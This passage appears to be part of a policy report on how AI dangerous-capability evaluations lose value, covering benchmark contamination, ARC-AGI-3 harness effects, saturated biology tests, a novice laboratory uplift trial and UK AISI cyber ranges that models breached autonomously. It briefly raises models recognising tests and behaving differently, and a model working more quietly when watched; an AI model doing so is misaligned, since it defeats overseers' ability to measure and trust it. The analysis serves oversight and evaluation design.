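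As a precaution, test authors can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file containing their questions. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that includes it. Testers can also check whether a finished model can reproduce the string, which would be strong evidence that it trained on the files. But the filter works only if developers use it, and people who quote a question in a paper or a forum often leave the string out. A model that cannot reproduce the string may still have seen the questions.

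A held-out test, whose questions are kept from developers and the public, gives better protection. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests for AI, uses such tests. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small visual games with no instructions. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI agent built to play them, lists 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on its previous contest, the foundation reports the best scores only on hidden tasks to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination.

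Comparing scores on public and hidden questions gives a rough measure of the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's own software. The model's official score was 7.8%. Contamination would produce a gap in that direction, but the hidden games may also be harder. To separate the two explanations, testers would need public and hidden sets of matched difficulty, or scores from people on both.

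Contamination can also be indirect. SWE-bench Verified tests models on programming tasks taken from real software projects. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly reflected how much of those projects a model had seen in training, and less its general ability to write code. Many of the tasks that models often failed also had faulty grading that rejected correct solutions. Such flaws can reveal memorisation. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, so a score of 99% suggests that the model learned the key.

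Test questions do not stay secret for ever. To test a model that runs on a company's own servers, a tester has to send the questions there and trust the company not to keep them. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were no less saturated than public ones, and they advise test authors not to rely on secrecy alone. Their evidence on this point is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The advice is still sound, because even if secrecy prevents a model from memorising the answers, the model can become good enough to work them out.

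### New capability profiles

When a capability profile changes, a test can miss a danger it would once have caught. Suppose the share of dangerous models that pass the invented test falls from 95% to 60%, because the rest are dangerous in ways the test does not cover. If 10% of harmless models still pass, a fail divides the odds of danger by 2.25 instead of 18. A regulator who put the probability of danger at 20% before the test would put it at 10% after a fail, compared with 1.4% before the change.

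This seems the most serious of the three failures for public safety, and it is also the hardest to notice. Regulators can spot a saturated test by its high scores, but a test that misses a new kind of danger can have the same moderate, well-spread scores as a working test.

A fixed test can stop being useful to regulators because it holds the model's working conditions constant, as well as the questions. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to produce each answer. They also warn that evaluations miss risks from using AI in new domains and for new tasks, because test conditions differ from real use.

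The simplest case is a test that leaves out the tools a model can use. OpenAI restricted access to Astra because of its cyber abilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played games when it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A test that lets a model reply only in text cannot measure that combination, even though an attacker might use it.

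More computing time lets a model check its work, drop a bad approach and try another. A test that stops after an hour, or after a set amount of text, measures what the model can do within that limit. If a task takes two days, a low score under a one-hour limit is weak evidence that the model cannot do it. The limit may have been reasonable when models lost track of a task after an hour, and become unreasonable once they could work for longer.

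A team of agents can complete long tasks that one agent would usually fail. Suppose a project has ten steps, one agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the project. The agent completes the project 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a second agent checks each step and gets four out of five mistakes corrected, each step succeeds 98% of the time and the whole project succeeds 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Neither agent has become more capable, so a test of one agent alone would still give 35%.

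The weak first result on CyberSecEval 2, described earlier, was a failure of elicitation. But a model's capabilities can also change after a test that was run as well as possible at the time. A model that failed a task in spring can succeed in autumn if someone releases better software for coordinating agents or if computing time becomes cheaper. The model itself has not changed, so a rule that requires tests only for new models would not require a retest.

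Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in real use.

### ARC-AGI-3: the setup is part of the score

ARC-AGI-3 is useful here, although it is not a dangerous-capability evaluation. Its builders tried to guard against memorisation by using unfamiliar games and a large hidden set, and they have published scores for the same model under different conditions.

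ARC Prize's scoring rewards efficiency. For each level, it takes the median number of actions used by people who completed the level, divides it by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model can earn only a small bonus for beating the human median, and later levels count for more. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human median therefore scores 25%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model couldn't finish the games.

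When the test appeared in March 2026, humans could solve all the games and leading models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, which puzzled its developers at OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. They traced much of the low score to the test's harness, the software that connects a model to the games. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When the record of play grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The developers changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,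 and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in the higher number. ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). In September, however, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games both ways and published both sets of results. "Reasoning effort" in the table is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

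| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, switching the setup changed Astra's score on the same games by 80 percentage points. On the standard setup, its score also varied greatly with the effort setting, and it did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. A rule covering any model that scored above 80% would have applied to Astra on one setup and exempted it on the other.

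Anyone comparing models has to keep the setup constant. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier model's 7.8%, because Astra's score came from the adapted setup and the earlier model's from the standard one. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase in less than two months.

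ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A regulator who wants to rule out a danger should give more weight to the adapted score, because both customers and attackers can use those features.

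In November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It beat the old model by almost eight points on the standard setup, where higher scores are still possible, but by 0.1 points on the adapted setup, where they are not. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on how testers run it.

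### How quickly tests wear out

On the adapted setup, leading models took about six months to go from barely being able to attempt ARC-AGI-3 to finishing it. Its builders had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could complete the games, but Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Earlier in the year, Akhtar and colleagues had named the ARC-AGI series as an example of expert-written tests that resisted saturation.

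Stanford HAI found the same pattern more widely, reporting that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI. By early 2026, the top 15 models scored within just over four points of one another on the harder version of MMLU. Some older tests lasted longer. Esposito and Zhang note that models took eighteen months to beat people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks.

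This evidence comes mostly from general benchmarks, which developers compete to top. Dangerous-capability evaluations might last longer, since nobody advertises a high score for help with weapons, but they largely measure abilities that developers are trying to improve for ordinary customers, such as recalling technical literature, writing code and planning. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports a testing company co-founder's claim that his company's agents had surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. His company sells testing services, so he has an interest in calling the public tests useless.

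In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, predicted in Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". These are arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. They did fail in the case of novices seeking biological weapons, so several companies added the safeguards mentioned earlier.

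Using several tests protects regulators less than it might seem, because one strong model can score near the maximum on all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model's release in September 2026, reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. A regulator who had relied on these three tests would have needed to replace them all at once.

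## What happened to the biological tests?

Between 2024 and 2026, leading models overtook human experts on the main public tests of biological knowledge, in one case in the same month the test appeared. Models still score far below the maximum on some of these tests. But a test can rule out a danger only for models that fail it, and leading models were passing each one within about fifteen months of its release.

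### The question sets

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, and the rest cover cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology questions were never very hard for the best models. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, answered 82% of them correctly, while guessing among the four options would give 25%.

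Li and colleagues also wanted to use the benchmark to test unlearning, which means making a model forget dangerous knowledge. This use doesn't depend on the benchmark being difficult. If a model scores 82% before unlearning and close to 25% after it, the drop is informative even if many other models also score 82%.

LAB-Bench followed in July 2024, with question sets that include laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. In 2025 Lennart Justen, one of WMDP's authors, compared models with experts on a range of biology benchmarks. He found that the leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks including WMDP's biology questions and LAB-Bench's cloning questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites his results as evidence that models outperform experts on tests of protocol development, troubleshooting and biological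 knowledge.

*LABBench2*, an April 2026 successor to LAB-Bench, is harder mainly because its questions take a different form. Models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and often have to find information or work with files. *LABBench2* reports accuracy 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench for matching groups of tasks. High LAB-Bench scores therefore overstated how capable models were in realistic conditions.

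The Virology Capabilities Test appeared in April 2025. A respondent usually has to select every correct statement and no false ones, so guessing seldom works. Most questions also include an image. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, while Zhang counted 322 questions in all.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released the same month as the test, scored 43.8%. The best models have therefore outscored the experts since the test was released.

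Scores have risen slowly since then. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 57.4% in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model). Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to the system card Anthropic published for it in September.

Anthropic had meanwhile updated the software that runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, but Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59% on the new one, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful. A score of 58% on 279 questions has a standard error of about three points, which supports that view. In the terms Akhtar and colleagues use, the test has stagnated rather than saturated, since the models still miss more than 40% of the marks. The remaining questions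 may be too hard for current models, or some of the official answers may be wrong.

Virologists can do laboratory work even though they answer only 22% of the questions correctly. A model's score of 58% is higher, but it doesn't show that the model could guide a beginner through the same work.

By November 2026 developers could also use the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which *Beam Model Technical Report* describes. Biosecurity experts selected the pathogens it covers for their potential use in weapons. This makes it more relevant to the risk of biological weapons than a general virology test, but it is still a test of knowledge.

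### Longer tasks

Some developers added tests in which a model works as an agent through a long design problem. Anthropic built two "long-form virology tasks" with outside specialists, and counts a score above 0.80 as notable. In the comparison published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, models scored between 0.79 and 1.00. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. The newer model scored below the best results from April, which suggests that the tasks no longer rank the leading models reliably.

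A different problem affected another of Anthropic's tests, which measures whether a model can design DNA that would pass the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic would see even a low level of concern only if a model did so for all ten. But the automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept designs that would not. Anthropic plans to retire the test, even though models could still score much higher, because it doubts that the scores reflect the danger.

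The newest automated tests measure research ability. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied the problem for one of them, an RNA sequence design task that it had given since 2018 to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. The data are unpublished, which protects the test against contamination. Anthropic set two marks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score.

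Mythos Preview passed the lower mark in April 2026 but did not consistently match the 90th percentile. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers in that job market. It had also begun to report two extra measures because they separated recent models better than the original measures did. It set no marks for the new measures.

The table shows the longest time each older test could have distinguished the leading models from its human or company standard. The real times may be shorter, because models may have passed that standard before anyone published the comparison.

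| Test | Published or in use from | Standard | Leading models had passed by | Longest useful period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology questions | March 2024 | Experts | Mid-2025 | About 15 months |
| LAB-Bench, cloning questions | July 2024 | Experts | Mid-2025 | About a year |
| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | Experts' average of 22.1% | April 2025 | None |
| Long-form virology tasks | May 2025 | Anthropic's mark of 0.80 | April 2026 | About 11 months |

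### What developers concluded as scores rose

In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations indicated its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It judged that o3 had not reached its High threshold but expected models to cross it soon.

Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4, published the following month, covered a wide range of biological tests, including LAB-Bench, questions about biological weapons, short computational tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, the long-form tasks, uplift trials and expert red-teaming. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the lower of its two biological thresholds, and released it with extra safeguards. By September 2026 Anthropic was down to three automated tests for that threshold, including the one it planned to retire.

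Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still included long-form tasks, virology questions and uplift trials. The company described the "zone of ambiguity" between low and high risk that same month. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the formal tests were "no longer good enough to tell us that much". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he called the biology results "a bit suspicious" but agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing level of safeguards. He also thought every other company's system was worse.

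From then on, the main question was whether models had reached Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns helping people with basic technical training make known ones. Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, without claiming to be certain. In June 2026 it decided Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.

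Anthropic had also changed the definition of CB-2. A model now reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the rare specialists whose expertise is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz called this "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and objected that Anthropic's system card presented the change as a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists CB-2 as an updated threshold.

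The disagreement is about how many barriers stand between a capable team and a novel weapon. Anthropic's definition implies that scarce expertise is by far the largest, so a model that cannot replace it adds little to the danger. Mowshowitz argues that many smaller barriers add up to a defence, and that a team might not need a specialist of that calibre at all. If so, a model that lowered several of these barriers could be dangerous without meeting the new definition. Mowshowitz seems right that the new threshold does not cover this route.

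Few automated tests can show whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, so Anthropic relies heavily on human experts. For Mythos 5.1, experts in biology and chemistry worked with the model on imagined attacks and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4. The chemists' disagreement supports doubts that red-teaming gives reproducible results.

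In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled in using AI models. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

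This result is consistent with the finding on CB-2, because that threshold refers to the few world-leading experts, not to ordinary specialists. It does show that the model had closed much of the gap below that level, but the result is fragile because there were only five teams.

Anthropic based its decision mostly on weaknesses that reviewers saw in Mythos 5.1. The model rarely produced novel ideas, extended a user's weak plan instead of challenging it, and made errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic had red-teamed a version with less safety training, and it acknowledged that this version might have shown the weaknesses more strongly than the released model. This modestly reduced its confidence. In an outside review, MCNAIR also noted that the decision depended on human-run evaluations. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion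 about that model, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

### A trial in a real laboratory

While models were overtaking experts on question sets, Hong and colleagues ran the trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier, the largest public test of whether models help novices with real laboratory work. Most of the researchers were at the organisation Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants had very little laboratory experience. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

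Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, with safety training but no technical instruction. Three of the tasks formed a core series that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received only the goal of each task and had to work out the method themselves.

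The AI group could use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that usually block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers consulted it on parts of the design but gave it no authority over the design.

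Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times as high.

The uncertainty is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Given the actual success rate in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

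Other results point to a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far.

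Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance. The analysis still suggests that very large effects are unlikely for the models and participants in the trial.

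The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the steps as separate tasks, not as one project. The absolute success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a real project would succeed. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could do.

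### How a saturated test and a null trial can both be right

A benchmark question describes a problem as an expert would, and a grader who knows the answer checks the model's reply. A novice using a model has to notice the problem, describe it, and decide whether to believe the reply. In the trial, models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use for cloning. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

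Some laboratory skill is also hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The participants also did not use the models' full capabilities. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test include one. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

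AI can help with one step of a long sequence without detectably raising the completion rate. It raised the success rate for growing cells by a factor of about 1.25. If it had the same effect on the whole sequence and changed nothing else, completion would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. Among 77 people, that is six successes instead of five, too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect.

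A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than a virologist and still give a beginner little help in the lab. The question sets overstated the danger from novices in mid-2025, at least for the tasks in this trial. The trial provides much less evidence about trained scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

The trial by Hong and colleagues also provides little evidence about later models. They finished collecting data on 22 August 2025 and published on 18 February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the eight-week trial, so participants could use these models for only the last part of it. By December 2026, the models that most participants relied on were well over a year old.

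A shorter study would become outdated less quickly, but novices need weeks to learn and repeat laboratory work. One remedy is to use a quick test to judge whether a trial's result still applies to newer models. If they scored about the same as the models in the trial, a regulator could expect a similar effect. If they scored much higher, the regulator could order another trial. This works only while the quick test still distinguishes between models, and only if a higher score means more help in the laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test might meet the first condition, since the best scores have risen by about 14 points since o3, but nobody has shown how much practical help that increase represents.

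### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its newest models on 9 November. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes parts of the system card about another team exercise, with one scenario on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 7.5 times the 16 hours the teams had. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model.

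The argument that the model had not crossed the threshold was again about quality. The model saved a great deal of time on the plans, but graders gave none of them more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only loosely relevant research and overestimating the novelty of a minor variation.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, since Mythos 5.2 was only a modest improvement on models below the threshold and was unlikely to have crossed it. But he wanted to know what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and their usefulness will then jump. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", he wrote.

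Anthropic's own findings give his doubt some support. In September, the company reported that better prompts and supporting software partly corrected Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort. A system card's account of a model's weaknesses could therefore become outdated if elicitation improves after release.

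## What happened to the cyber tests?

By early 2026, leading models could solve nearly every puzzle in the best-known public test of hacking ability, and evaluators were turning to simulated company networks. In April a model completed one of the UK government's simulated networks from start to finish for the first time. By December the testers had used the government's hardest network for the first time, and two models had broken into it in every completed run.

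### Hacking puzzles

The older tests use capture the flag, a format from human competitions. The organisers build a system with a deliberate weakness and hide a piece of text, the flag, inside it. Anyone who submits the right text has almost certainly found a way in, so software can grade the answer.

Cybench, the best-known public set, appeared in August 2024 with 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. The best model then, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of them without hints. About 18 months later, in February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model solved nearly all of them when it could make repeated attempts. The company said the model had saturated all of its current cyber evaluations, so it could no longer use them to track progress. The same month, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

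Some testers had given up on the public tests earlier. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells continuous red-teaming, so it has an interest in that verdict.

Anthropic's results a few months later support calling the tests "saturated" for the best models. A public puzzle set can still measure weaker models, so "useless" goes too far.

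The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, has its own puzzles, graded from beginner to expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives average scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on the expert puzzles, a difference within AISI's margin of error. Mythos Preview's score differed by more than this gap between AISI's two reports. The expert puzzles still left room for improvement, but the scores could not show which of the two best models was better.

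Some other tests use flaws found in real software. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one of these, ExploitBench, in September 2026. According to Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, the original test no longer distinguished between models, so it was rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. On a harder test called ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%.

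Contamination could explain part of the drop from 100% to 39%, since descriptions and fixes for older flaws have had more time to reach training data. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the lower score is better evidence of how well the model would exploit a flaw that was not in its training data.

### The first simulated networks

Even an expert-level puzzle tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company can involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

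In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps let AISI compare models before any of them could finish.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on operational technology, the computer systems that control machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached those systems, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking them.

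GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyberattack abilities increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy rather than from training aimed at cyberattacks. If so, a developer cannot keep a model below a cyber threshold just by leaving hacking out of its training.

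Cooling Tower remained unsolved for about another month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's May report that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The new version also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With only ten attempts per version, chance could explain that increase, but not the first completion of the Cooling Tower range by any model.

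AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

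These estimates give a rough idea of how long a new test might last. If its tasks are eight times as long as those that models can complete, models need three doublings to catch up, which takes two years at the November rate and 14 months at the February rate. At the February rate, if testers need five months to build the test, models will catch up about nine months after it is ready.

### Zero Energy

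AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

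Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. When builders plant a route, they know that success is possible and can measure a model's progress. Without one, a model might fail only because there is no way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. AISI had tested three OpenAI models.

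| Model | Result | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The two Astra models showed there was a way in, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were not due to an impossible task. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompting.

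The Astra models received only a goal and no human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Three conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company would be. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally restrict help with hacking. The network had automated protection, but no security team monitored it or responded to the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

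The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The result therefore does not show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limitations from the technical report. One standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The models also only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network.

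AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do with it. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help. Only approved security users can access a more permissive version, and OpenAI monitors its use.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model meets that threshold if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy mainly provides evidence about the second ability.

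That evidence is strong but not conclusive, because Zero Energy is one simulated network and the setup error weakened its defences. The three models' results do fit OpenAI's ratings. Both models rated Critical succeeded on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, failed every time.

### What a beaten range can and cannot show

Beating a cyber range is more direct evidence of danger than passing a virology quiz, because the model has to carry out an attack on a simulated target rather than answer questions about laboratory work. When Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network.

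Repeated success also shows that a model is reliable. A model with a 78% chance of succeeding in each run would pass all 12 of 12 independent runs only about 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is therefore probably above 78%, at least under the same conditions.

A range that leading models have already completed can also help regulators track how far weaker models lag. AISI has used The Last Ones to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed ones. In its 2025 evaluations the open models lagged by six to ten months, and its later tests found a smaller gap. These results only cover progress up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A regulator might want to know when an open-weight model first completes the range, because once the weights are released, the developer can't restrict who uses the model.

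Zero Energy does not test how a model would fare against people trying to stop it, because no defenders were there to notice an intrusion, cut off a machine or change a password. According to Thesis9, the test therefore provides no evidence on whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage in a live network.

Live defenders could make a large difference. Suppose that a security team had an independent 10% chance each hour of detecting and stopping an intruder. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape detection about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4). One lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape about 1% of the time. Both models succeed in every run without defenders, but the faster one would be far more dangerous when defenders were present. The 10% figure is invented, and a model might work more quietly if it knew that someone was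 watching.

Most real networks are also larger than Zero Energy, and most companies rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy did not include. It had no real users either, and none of the old, forgotten equipment that builds up in a working company. These differences would give an attacker on a real network more ways in, but also more to search through.

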